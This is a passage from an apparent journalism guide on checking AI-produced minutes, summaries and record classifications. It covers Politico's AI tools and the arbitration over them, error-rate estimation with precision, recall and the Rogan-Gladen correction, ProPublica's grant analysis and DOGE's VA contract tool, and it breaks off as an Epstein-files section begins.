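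Reporters have long been able to check a summary of a meeting against minutes written by a clerk who listened to the discussion, but now software may have drafted both. Heather Minor, the town clerk of Long View, North Carolina, used to spend four to eight hours on the minutes of each meeting and now spends 30 to 60 minutes using a product called ClerkMinutes, Smart Cities Dive reports. According to Government Technology, the product launched in 2024 for a market of more than 34,000 municipal clerks and produces a record of what officials did and other relevant information.

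Minor said the software had saved her "a ton of errors", and it may well produce better minutes than a tired clerk. But half an hour is too short to replay a two-hour meeting, so the final minutes may include sentences that no human checked.

Minutes drafted with AI are a weaker check on another AI summary. Suppose a newsroom's tool and a clerk's tool each get 2% of votes wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vote only once in 2,500 votes, so agreement between them is strong evidence. If both work from the same faulty transcript, they could be wrong together as often as once in 50. Using separate transcripts only partly solves this, because a mumbled motion or a poor microphone can cause the same error in both.

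McKay's town ran into this problem when it tried Otter AI, a transcription service, for its minutes in 2024. The software had trouble with "abutters", the New England term for owners of neighboring land, and McKay spent an hour trying to get it to stop confusing the word with "butter". For one meeting, McKay and another secretary produced both human and AI minutes. The AI version took four times as long because they first had to correct its transcript. Long View had the opposite experience, perhaps because of better audio or a newer product. Neither account gives the number of errors in the finished minutes.

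Some cities have decided that checking AI minutes would use up the savings. When a commissioner proposed AI minutes as a more comprehensive and less subjective record, city manager Jana Ecker advised against it, Downtown Publications reports. She said an employee would still have to read and correct them to comply with the state's open meetings law and Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual of meeting procedure. The Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights Meetings and Minutes* (2025) recommends that cities use AI to help draft minutes but keep official approval, label AI transcripts and summaries, and note whether staff have reviewed them.

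A label of that kind shows a reporter when to check the recording, which is now the best evidence of what happened and may be the only record of the debate. In 2022, Pleasanton, California, adopted "action minutes", which record what a council did but not what its members said. *Action Minutes for City Council Meetings* (Beaudin and Kwong, 2026) explains that the city extended how long it keeps recordings to support the change. Not every town will keep them as long, so a reporter should download the video of any meeting that might lead to a story.

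Approved minutes are the official record even if they are wrong. If the recording shows the council only discussing money for Memorial Field but the minutes record an approval, a reporter should ask the clerk which is correct before publishing either version, and the discrepancy may itself be worth reporting.

### Towns without a reporter

The case for automated newsletters is strongest in places like Belfast, Maine. Council members there told Cochran that four reporters covered them 25 years ago, two or three did 15 years ago, and none do now. The number of journalists in the state fell from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years, according to Maine Department of Labor figures cited in the Columbia Journalism Review. Mark Stodder, who chairs the Maine Trust for Local News, a network of news outlets, said it was impossible to attend or even watch all the state's public meetings.

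In such a town, the alternative to a flawed newsletter is usually no coverage. At $25 a meeting, two meetings a month would cost $600 a year, far less than a reporter. Residents would at least learn that the council was discussing Memorial Field, and anyone interested could follow the link to the video. Cochran's stated aim is to make a good number of people slightly better informed, using facts instead of their neighbors' rumors.

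But a town without a reporter also has nobody to correct the newsletter. The Monitor could explain what the Concord council had done because McLaughlin had covered the meeting, and the Gallup Sun's report exposed Prism's wrong date. In Belfast, a false report of an approval might go uncorrected until someone complained to the council.

AI is also weak at choosing what to include. The founder of See Gov, which makes short highlight videos of public meetings, gave an AI a four-hour meeting and found that the items it chose were not necessarily the most newsworthy. See Gov instead breaks the transcript into short "moments", as described in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *New tool combines AI, human judgment to create video highlights from public meetings*. A volunteer or part-time editor who knows the town could review a list of such moments much faster than a recording.

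Newsletters could also make status errors easier to catch. They could print the motion's wording and the vote count beside every "approved", link to that moment in the video, and use "discussed" wherever the software finds no vote. In Concord, the newsletter would have had no motion or vote count to print beside Memorial Field.

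## Politico's unedited AI summaries and policy reports

In 2024 and 2025, Politico, a news organization that covers politics and policy, released unedited AI summaries and reports, and an arbitrator ruled that this broke its contract with its journalists' union. Politico advertises more than 500 journalists and analysts, so it had far more people available to check AI text than the startups behind the Concord and Gallup stories.

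One product, Live Summaries, put AI-written updates on Politico's homepage during major events. Politico used it for the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and, weeks later, for the vice-presidential debate between JD Vance and Tim Walz. Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly* quotes reporting by the technology writer Brian Merchant that staff heard about the tool an hour before its launch.

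The other product, Report Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for lobbyists and other policy professionals. A subscriber typed a question and received a report of about 500 words with a headline and citations. The software drew only on Politico's archive of more than a million news articles, analyses and legislative texts, and linked the sources for each paragraph, according to POLITICO Pro's *POLITICO’s Policy Intelligence Assistant*. In *Reimagining policy research with AI*, Capitol AI, which built the tool with Politico, calls this closed archive a "walled garden" and puts the cost of each additional report at $0.

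### What the tools got wrong

Most of the known errors come from Politico's own journalists, who tested Report Builder and complained about the live summaries.

| Product | What went wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Live Summaries | Misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother | Spelling, possibly from a faulty transcript |
| Live Summaries | Credited political actions to the wrong people | Unsupported addition |
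| Live Summaries | Left out context | Omission, perhaps a dropped caveat |
| Live Summaries | Repeated terms that Politico's style rules forbid | Breach of style |
| Report Builder | Described the overturning of Roe v. Wade as still to come | Status error |
| Report Builder | Described lobbying by two groups that don't exist | Unsupported addition |
| Report Builder | Presented Donald Trump's oil policies as Joe Biden's | Unsupported addition and omission |

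Public accounts give few details about the live summaries. On the day of the arbitration hearing, the union complained that one summary had used the phrase "criminal migrants" and misattributed political actions. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) doesn't identify those actions. Merchant reported that during the debate, the tool repeated Vance's comments about "illegal immigrants", another term that Politico's writers aren't allowed to use.

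A summary that repeats a politician's exact words matches the record, so comparing it with a transcript would not reveal a problem. An editor would have replaced the phrase or put it in quotation marks. If the summary also failed to attribute the phrase to Vance, readers would have taken it as Politico's own description, and the summary would also have dropped a caveat.

Ariel Wittenberg, a Politico reporter who chairs the union's unit there, asked Report Builder about "The Impact of President Biden's Oil Policies". The tool wrote a page and a half, but Wittenberg said every policy in it was Trump's, so it left out everything Biden had done. The report cited real articles by Politico journalists, so a subscriber who noticed the mistake might have blamed those journalists. This may have happened because by 2025 many of the newest articles about Biden's oil policies were about Trump reversing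 them. A search for "Biden" and "oil" would then return articles mainly about Trump.

*Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that a staff member asked the tool a trick question about what two fictitious groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool treated both groups as real and invented positions for them, with the basket weavers wanting stronger data privacy rules and the plumbers supporting Senator Ted Cruz's No Tax on Tips Act.

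Much of the answer about the plumbers could be accurate. It named the bill's sponsor, gave the $25,000 limit on deductions and mentioned the loss of federal revenue. Its only claims about the League were that the group was lobbying on the bill, supported it and knew about the drawbacks. Someone who checked the facts about the bill might find them all correct and still miss that the League was fictional.

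No subscriber would ask that question in earnest, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a subscriber might well ask about a small trade association that Politico had never covered, and an invented position for a real group would be much harder to spot. Politico encouraged such questions by including a sample prompt on its sales page about a policy's key stakeholders and their positions.

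### How an old article becomes a current report

The error about abortion law shows how a report can be wrong even if its source was right. Report Builder wrote that "with the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", Republican lawmakers in Indiana were considering a special session to strengthen the state's position against abortion. Both events had already happened. The Supreme Court overturned Roe in June 2022, nearly three years before the tool launched, and Indiana's legislature held its special session and passed a near-total ban that August. Politico itself had revealed the ruling in advance by publishing a leaked draft.

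A model can't read a million documents for every question, so the software searches the archive for passages that seem relevant and gives the model only those. This step is called retrieval. Politico and Capitol AI don't explain how their search ranked passages, but such searches commonly rank them by how closely they match the question in wording or meaning, regardless of date.

Suppose a subscriber asks "What are Indiana Republicans doing about abortion?" and the archive contains these three invented headlines:

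| Date | Headline |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | "With Roe in doubt, Indiana Republicans weigh special session on abortion" |
| June 2022 | "Supreme Court overturns Roe v. Wade" |
| August 2022 | "Holcomb signs near-total abortion ban" |

The May article is the best match because it mentions Indiana, Republicans and abortion. The June article doesn't mention Indiana, and the August one names the governor but not the state or the party. If the search passes only the May article to the model, the model will probably keep the article's present tense when rewriting it.

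The model had very likely learned during training that the court overturned Roe. But a product that is supposed to use only Politico's archive has to limit the model's reliance on anything else, and this may have stopped the model from correcting the old article.

A subscriber who clicked on the citation would find an article that supported the report, so the support rate measured against that article would be 100%. The subscriber could notice the problem only from the article's date. Anyone checking a citation therefore also has to check when the source was published and whether anything newer has replaced it.

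Reporters who search council documents face the same risk, because a search can return an agenda, which lists what a board may do, ahead of the minutes, which record what it did. An agenda with the line "The board will consider renewing the Harlan Services contract" could easily outrank minutes with the line "Item 7 failed, 3–4". Software can reduce the risk by giving the model the date of every passage, fetching the newest document on the subject as well as the closest match, and requiring wording such as "as of May 2022". Tani reported that Politico's product team corrected the Roe error after journalists pointed it out. Correcting that one topic would not have prevented the same mistake about another law or vote.

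### What the contract required

Journalists at Politico and E&E News, its energy and environment publication, formed the PEN Guild in 2021. They reached a tentative first contract after 20 months of negotiations, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*, and ratified it in 2024.

The contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also covers AI that assists in newsgathering, which includes the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information", as quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*. This use must follow Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight.

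These terms set no minimum level of accuracy. The notice requirement gives journalists time to test a tool and object to it, but bargaining could still end with an agreement to launch a tool that makes mistakes. The ethics and oversight clause is more useful for preventing errors, provided it applies to the product.

### Management's defense

Much of the arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025 dealt with whether that clause applied. Nieman Lab obtained the transcript, and *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) includes its account. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its reports. In management's view, newsroom standards therefore did not apply to this experimental tool.

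According to MediaPost's *AI Fail*, Schatz was asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports on Politico's website. He said no, because the information in them "does not reflect reality", and added, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article".

Management was right that editors can't review a report that software writes for one subscriber within seconds. Human review would delay the reports and make each one far more expensive. Politico's leaders also compared the tool to a search engine for existing articles, and the tool carried prominent notices that it was still in testing.

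But a search engine sends the reader to an article that an editor has approved, while Report Builder generated new text. On its sales page, Politico also promised reports that were "stakeholder-ready at generation" and told subscribers to "feel confident" that the underlying information was accurate. Capitol AI advertised faster policy intelligence "without compromising editorial standards". These promises are hard to reconcile with the argument that editorial standards didn't apply.

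The defense applied even less well to Live Summaries, which appeared on the homepage among Politico's own journalism. MediaPost calls that tool LETO and says it was subject to editorial control but too fast for editors to keep up with. If so, editors could step in after an error appeared but had little chance to prevent it.

### The ruling and the closure

The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico's use of both products had violated the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Live Summaries ran prominently on the homepage without human editing. The summaries contained factual errors, lacked context and broke Politico's style rules, and Politico did not correct them. He also found "glaring errors" and misinterpretations in Report Builder's output, which no editor had reviewed. Politico had not given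 the union the required notice or a chance to bargain over either tool.

The arbitrator also wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. His finding concerned two unedited products, not AI output that an editor had checked. A summary that left out the quoted phrase would make the finding appear to cover AI in journalism generally.

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honor the contract. Their statement, which appears in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025), doesn't discuss the errors. They wrote that machines "can scrape and summarise" but can't build trust with sources, although the quality of the AI summaries had been part of the dispute.

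In May 2026, after months of negotiations, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The closure was a negotiated remedy, so it leaves open whether better software or more oversight could have fixed the tools.

### What the evidence can support

Report Builder's error rate can't be calculated from this case. Journalists found the errors with a handful of prompts, at least one of which they designed to make the tool fail, and nobody has published the total number of reports. Five bad reports would be a 10% failure rate if the tool had produced 50 reports, but 0.1% if it had produced 5,000. Politico could have estimated the rate by having journalists check a random sample of the reports subscribers requested.

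Most public information about the ruling also comes from the union, which won. Ponsford attributes the list of findings to the union, whose releases are not always precise. The May 2026 release puts the first grievances over both products in August 2024, but Politico announced Report Builder that September and launched it the following March. The July 2025 release said the tool's output stated that Roe "remains law", but the sentence about Indiana implied this without quite stating it.

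The releases also describe the live errors differently. The union said in July that Politico had "quietly removed" them, and in December that the arbitrator had found they "were not corrected". Merchant reported that Politico took down the entry containing the misspelled name without publishing a correction, which may explain the difference.

There is better evidence for the faults in Report Builder's reports. Tani published the tool's wording about Roe and the two fictional groups. Schatz, testifying for management, conceded that the reports he was shown were unfit to publish.

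### Union contracts as a source of AI rules

Newsrooms can change or ignore AI policies they write themselves. The PEN Guild could take Politico to an outside arbitrator because the rules were in a contract. Contract wording also decides disputes at McClatchy, a newspaper chain with a tool that produces AI versions of reporters' stories. Kathy Vetter, the chain's chief of staff for local news, said the company would put reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract didn't prohibit it, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

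Few journalists have this protection. About one in six at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, although another 41% said they would join one if they could. Politico's contract lasts only three years, after which the union will have to negotiate its AI terms again.

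## Sorting thousands of records with a measured error rate

Report Builder's error rate is unknown, but a reporter with thousands of similar records can estimate a model's error rate. The model answers the same question about each record, and its answers fill one column of a spreadsheet. People then answer that question for a random sample of the rows, and the share of answers that differ is the estimate.

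Data journalists call this classification if the answer is a category, such as whether a police report describes a car chase, and extraction if it is a detail from the record, such as a contract's price. Both tasks condense a record more than a summary does. A 40-page contract may become a single "no", with no surrounding text that could alert a reporter to an error.

Before language models, a reporter could either read every row or search for keywords, which misses misspellings and indirect wording. *Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy* (2026), published by the association Investigative Reporters and Editors, recommends having a model read the records but leaving the judgment to people. When the journalists disagree with the model about a record, the journalists' answer counts as correct by definition. If neither they nor their expert sources can tell whether an answer is correct,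 they shouldn't rely on the model for that question.

The hand-labeled sample is the evaluation set. IRE recommends at least several dozen records and ideally a few hundred.

### Elon Musk's posts about race

The journalist who wrote IRE's guide used this method for The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s online posts show him increasingly focused on race and whiteness* (2026). The Post found that about 850 of Musk's posts on X over seven months, or 6%, were about race, nearly three times the rate for the previous two years.

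The guide lists five things that a published method must state. The Post's method note covers all of them.

| What to state | What the Post published |
|---|---|
| The dataset | 65,918 posts from January 2023 to mid-April 2026, including 31,663 replies and 5,146 retweets |
| The model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| The definition | Posts about race or racism, about white people as a distinct group, or about mostly white countries losing their character |
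| The size of the evaluation set | 400 posts |
| The accuracy | 93% |

If reporters correct some of the model's answers by hand, the last item should also give the accuracy of the figures in the story.

A different 400 posts would have given a slightly different accuracy. For a random sample, the usual 95% interval is

0.93 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400) = 0.93 ± 0.025

or about 90.5% to 95.5%. If the Post repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the accuracy it would get by checking every post. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection. With only 50 posts it would be about 7 points either way, and halving it takes four times as many posts.

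The interval doesn't cover every source of error. IRE advises journalists to change the prompt or the model until the accuracy is good enough. But if they test ten prompts on the same 400 records, the best score will be partly due to luck. palewi.re's *Evaluation*, a chapter of Ben Welsh's guide to classification for journalists, splits a labeled sample of 250 and tests the model on two-thirds of it. A newsroom could use the other third to improve its prompt and publish only the score from the two-thirds kept for testing.

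### How a 95% accurate model can be wrong about half its flags

Suppose a city has 10,000 contracts and awarded 500 of them without competing bids. A model finds 90% of the 500 and correctly rejects 95% of the other 9,500.

| | Model answers "no-bid" | Model answers "competitive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually no-bid | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Actually competitive | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

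The model classifies 9,475 contracts correctly, an accuracy of 94.75%. But it flags 925 as no-bid, and a story that reported that figure would nearly double the true number. The accuracy is high because most contracts are competitive and the model gets most of those right. A program that labeled every contract competitive would be 95% accurate without finding any no-bid contracts.

Precision and recall reveal the problem. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, here 450 of 925, or 48.6%. Recall is the share of true cases the model finds, here 450 of 500, or 90%. They correspond to the support rate and coverage of a single summary, respectively.

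Welsh's guide includes real output from a small example in which a model sorted 168 payees into bars, hotels, restaurants and "other" with 93% accuracy, the same figure as the Post's. The model labeled eight payees as bars, and only two were. Its recall for bars was 100%, but the sample contained just two bars, and finding both is compatible with a true recall as low as 16%. An older kind of program, trained on a few dozen labeled payees, reached 67% accuracy by putting almost everything under "other".

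The rarer a category is, the larger the share of a model's flags that will be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which estimates how common banned posts are on a platform, calculates that if one post in 1,000 breaks the rules and a model wrongly flags only one harmless post in 1,000, about half the posts it flags will be harmless.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the reporter will use the flags. If they are leads, low precision wastes some reading time, while low recall loses stories. The Baltimore Banner measures both kinds of mistake in a tool that ranks leads from more than 100 Maryland sources, according to Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026). Before accusing a named person, a reporter has to read the record behind every flag. In the example, reading the records behind all 925 flags would remove the 475 false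 ones but would not find the 50 missed contracts, so the story could report "at least 450".

A project that publishes California police records does this for serious cases. According to Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*, the project's staff read every case that the software flags as misconduct. They also test their models on samples from every year and every type of agency. An average over the whole collection could hide a high error rate on, for example, one sheriff's department's old scanned forms.

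### What 93% means for the Post's story

Since 6% of Musk's recent posts were about race, labeling every post "not about race" would have been about 94% accurate for those months. If the earlier rate was around 2%, the same label would have been about 97% accurate for the whole collection. The Post's 93% accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how many of the 850 flags were right.

The figures are also hard to reconcile if the 400 posts were a random sample. The model would have flagged about 12 of them, and 28 of its answers were wrong. Even if all 12 flags were false, at least 16 of the errors would have been posts about race that the model missed, which is more than it flagged. Perhaps the Post added extra posts about race to the sample, which is a sensible way to test a rare category, or removed false flags before it counted. The Post doesn't explain in its method note how it chose the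 400 posts. Precision and recall would have been more informative than accuracy, and the Post could have calculated both from the same labels.

The increase is more reliable than the count, because a steady rate of false flags makes a rise look smaller than it is. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of posts in both periods, removing those flags would reduce the recent rate from 6% to 5% and the earlier rate from about 2% to 1%, so the true increase would be about fivefold rather than threefold. The claim that Musk posted about race on 166 of 197 days is more fragile, because a single false flag can add a day to the total.

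### Correcting the count

A newsroom that knows a model's error rates can estimate the true total even if it doesn't know which flags are wrong. Let t be the true share of no-bid contracts and f the share that the model flags. Call the recall r, and let s be the specificity, which is the share of competitive contracts that the model correctly rejects. The flags consist of the true cases it finds and the other contracts it wrongly flags:

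f = r × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

In the example, f is 0.0925, r is 0.90 and s is 0.95:

t = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05

This recovers the true rate of 5%. The numerator subtracts the 5% of contracts that the model would flag even if there were no true cases. The denominator corrects for the cases the model misses and for the numerator subtracting slightly too much.

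Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes when it fails. If a model flags true and false cases at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information. A result below zero means the error rates don't fit the data. If the model in the example had flagged only 3% of the contracts, the formula would give −2.4%, a sign that the 95% specificity was measured on a different kind of record.

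The correction can change a finding considerably. In *AraCrypto-ML*, Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues (2026) had a model label 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency and had people label 1,000 of them. The model classed 23.9% of the posts as promotional, with a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.54. The corrected figure was 15.0% (interval 12.2% to 17.6%). The model had often labeled hype as promotion. One mislabeled post claimed that Bitcoin could make you a millionaire but didn't ask readers to do anything.

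A corrected figure can look more precise than it is. If the newsroom in the contract example labels 400 random contracts, it should expect only about 20 to be no-bid. With so few, the variance formula in Edwards and colleagues' paper gives an interval of about 2.3% to 7.7%, or 230 to 770 contracts. In the paper's example, 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the corrected estimate was 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, partly because the specificity figure came from only 32 people. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to two AI systems with 48 labeled rows each and concluded that this was too few for "a precise corrected headline".

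A newsroom that draws its sample from the same 10,000 contracts has a better option. In a typical sample of 400, the model would flag 37 contracts, 18 of them correctly, and miss 2 of the 363 it didn't flag. The newsroom can scale up each group separately:

925 × 18/37 + 9,075 × 2/363 = 450 + 50 = 500

The answer is the same, but the interval narrows to about 3.4% to 6.6%. Simply counting the 20 no-bid contracts in the sample would give an interval of 2.9% to 7.1%, which is also narrower than the one from the Rogan-Gladen correction. That correction is most useful when the error rates come from an earlier test on similar records and the newsroom can't label a new sample.

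### When the people labeling disagree

All these calculations assume the human labels are correct. In the cryptocurrency study, two people labeled the 1,000 posts independently and disagreed about 399 of them, so a third person settled the disputes without seeing the model's labels. With the settled labels, the corrected share of educational posts was 19.5%. It would have been 12.7% with the first person's labels alone and 24.0% with the second person's. This range is wider than the interval for sampling error, which ran from 16.8% to 22.4%.

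A newsroom can check for this problem by having two reporters label the same records separately. If they often disagree, the definition is probably too vague for a model as well. Reporters have much less room to disagree about whether a contract states that the city received only one bid than about whether a post is about race.

The choice of model and prompt can also change the conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses in social science. Even with the best models of the time, the labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Some of these conclusions missed an effect, and others exaggerated or reversed one. Better models reduced the risk without removing it, and anyone who wanted a particular result could easily get it by changing the setup. So a newsroom should choose the prompt that scores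 best on the evaluation set, before anyone sees how it affects the story's main number.

### The grants on Ted Cruz's list

In 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, used a model to find examples, a task that requires a different kind of check. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had released a database of more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants worth over $2.05 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee said in *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* that the grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". ProPublica reported that Cruz's staff had built the list by searching grant descriptions for 699 terms and had not read every grant.

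ProPublica ran all the descriptions through one of the models behind ChatGPT. Charles Ornstein, a managing editor, published part of the prompt in March 2025. It told the model to work as an investigative journalist and fill in three fields for each grant:

- a short description of why someone might single out the grant as "woke", with the instruction "Leave this blank if it's unclear"
- an explanation of why Cruz's office had put it in particular categories, such as race or gender
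- a brief quotation from the grant's description to support that explanation

The reporters were most interested in the blanks, which suggested grants with no obvious connection to Cruz's themes. It was therefore essential to let the model leave a field blank. The prompt's wording assumed that each grant had been flagged for a reason, and a model that had to answer could have invented one. The reporters could easily check the other answers by searching the text for the quotations. Blanks had no quotations, so the reporters read the researchers' full summaries of those grants and many others, including every grant in the story.

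One was a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved and spread. Its application used "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. A project on sensors for infectious diseases used "POC" to mean "point of care", not "people of color". Staff confirmed every detail and contacted all the people and agencies they named.

ProPublica published no accuracy figure. Its story didn't need one because it reported that Cruz's list included "numerous examples" of unrelated science, and a few dozen verified grants are enough to support that. It would have needed a labeled random sample to claim that a certain percentage of the list was unrelated.

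*Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hand check of 100 random grants from a list compiled by keyword search. The blogger judged that 40 fit Cruz's label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit, which in effect measured the search's precision. Allowing for sampling error, about 30% to 50% of the full list, or roughly 1,000 to 1,700 grants, did not fit. These are one person's judgments on a politically charged question, although the blogger considered most cases clear. Reading the 100 grants took an hour, so one person could have read the whole list in about 34 hours, and a newsroom with a few thousand short records may not need a model.

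In 2023, ProPublica and The Salt Lake Tribune also used AI to look for sexual misconduct in disciplinary reports about Utah's mental health professionals. The reporters gave the model keywords and examples of confirmed cases. Two reporters then checked each result against licensing records, according to ProPublica.

Members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group Elon Musk then ran, asked ChatGPT a much cruder question about humanities grants: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (Fortune, 2026). The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and fit in 120 characters. The prompt didn't define DEI, and because it said "at all", a passing mention could be enough for a "yes". DOGE used the answers to choose which grants to terminate. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled that the terminations were unlawful and violated the constitutional rights to free speech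 and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

### What DOGE's tool read in veterans' contracts

DOGE also used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). A source gave ProPublica internal documents, including the tool's code and some of its results, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, finished the tool's first version on his second day at DOGE.

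The tool used a model to first extract details such as the contract number and total value, then classify each contract as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation, or not. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the line of code that made this cut, with a comment that it was "to stay within token limits". OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

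At 500 words a page, 2,500 words is five pages, or a tenth of a 50-page contract. Even the most capable model will omit whatever is in the other 45 pages, and the spreadsheet doesn't show this. "Not found" in a column means only that the information wasn't in the first five pages or that the model overlooked it, but it looks like a fact about the whole contract. This probably affected the DEI flags. Lavingia told the model to flag contracts related to DEI, but it flagged very few, and procurement experts told ProPublica that such information rarely appears in a contract's opening pages.

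For one contract, the model returned "not found" for every field and still classified it as munchable. Its rationale was that the work was probably administrative because there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which are described in the contract as "critical safety devices". A simple rule that sent every record with empty fields to a person would have caught the error.

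The dollar values were wrong for a different reason. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The model had an outdated version of some contracts, and for others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were already in public databases such as USASpending, so extracting them again could only add errors. Anyone who sorted the column by value would have noticed the repeated amount.

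ProPublica also found that the prompt's only clarifications about past errors addressed cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts. Changing a prompt to flag more contracts tends to raise recall and lower precision, and nobody can measure how much precision drops without an evaluation set.

Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes but told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the values and that no contract ended "without human review". The VA said its employees reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research, but this doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations.

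A watchdog report in September 2026 partly supports the department. Some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews, but these generally complied with the rules for ending contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). The terminated contracts were worth $1.1 billion, not the $120.9 billion the department first reported (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Lavingia's tool may have had nothing to do with the higher figure.

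A newsroom can easily find records that will be cut off by counting the characters in each one before a run and listing those over the limit. It can then split long records into pieces and ask the question about each piece, but errors add up over the pieces as they do over the sentences of a summary. A model that wrongly flags 5% of pieces has about a 40% chance of wrongly flagging a ten-piece contract, if its errors are independent. The newsroom therefore has to measure the error rate for whole contracts, and the people who label the sample have to read each contract in full. If they read only the 10,000 characters that the model read, they may agree with it perfectly and miss everything after the cut.

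### Leaving arithmetic to ordinary code

Reporters usually want to add or compare the numbers in a column. American City Business Journals, which publishes business news in 44 markets, at first let its models do these calculations for a tool that looks for stories in public records. The models made up numbers instead of calculating them, according to *Large Language Mathematicians*, a conference session by the company's editorial product manager (Bird, 2026).

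A model predicts a total the same way it predicts any other text, so it can produce a plausible number that isn't the sum. According to Consumer Reports, the company now has the model identify what the columns in a messy record contain and put the data in order, while ordinary JavaScript does the arithmetic and checks the results. Many current chatbots can write and run such code, and a reporter who saves the code can rerun it and get the same answer.

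Suppose a contract has an original price of $180,000 and two later increases of $24,500 and $9,750. The model extracts the three amounts, and the code adds them to get $214,250. If the contract gives its own total, the code can compare the two totals and send any mismatch to a reporter. A mismatch could mean that the model misread a number or missed an increase, or that the city added wrongly, which might be a story.

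The code can't correct a wrong number that passes its checks. Perfect arithmetic on the amounts for DOGE's 1,100 contracts would still have produced a meaningless total of $37.4 billion. The amounts still need their own evaluation set, in which people look up the correct value for a random sample of contracts.

Ordinary code may also be better at extracting data from forms with a fixed layout. According to a GIJN webinar, one newsroom found that generative AI couldn't reliably extract data from disclosure forms and went back to PDF Plumber, a free program for pulling text and tables out of PDF files. Such a program usually makes the same mistake on every form with the same layout, so a reporter who finds the error once can fix it everywhere.

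## Searching the Epstein files

On 30 January 2026 the US government released more than three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein, along with over 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Publishes 3.5 Million Responsive Pages*. Epstein, a financier with many powerful friends, died in jail in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. At a minute per page, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read the release. The spreadsheet method that works on contracts and grants didn't suit it either, because no single question fits emails, depositions and news clippings alike, so reporters had to search the files.

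The Epstein files were difficult to search. CJR's *In the DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026) describes pages in no sensible order, in files with names such as "EFTA00008716.pdf". The Justice Department's search page, *Epstein Library*, warns that handwriting and some other material may not be searchable. The department told Congress in a letter, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), that some emails appear cut off or full of stray symbols.

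### How five newsrooms divided the files

Editors at five news organizations described their methods to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford University.

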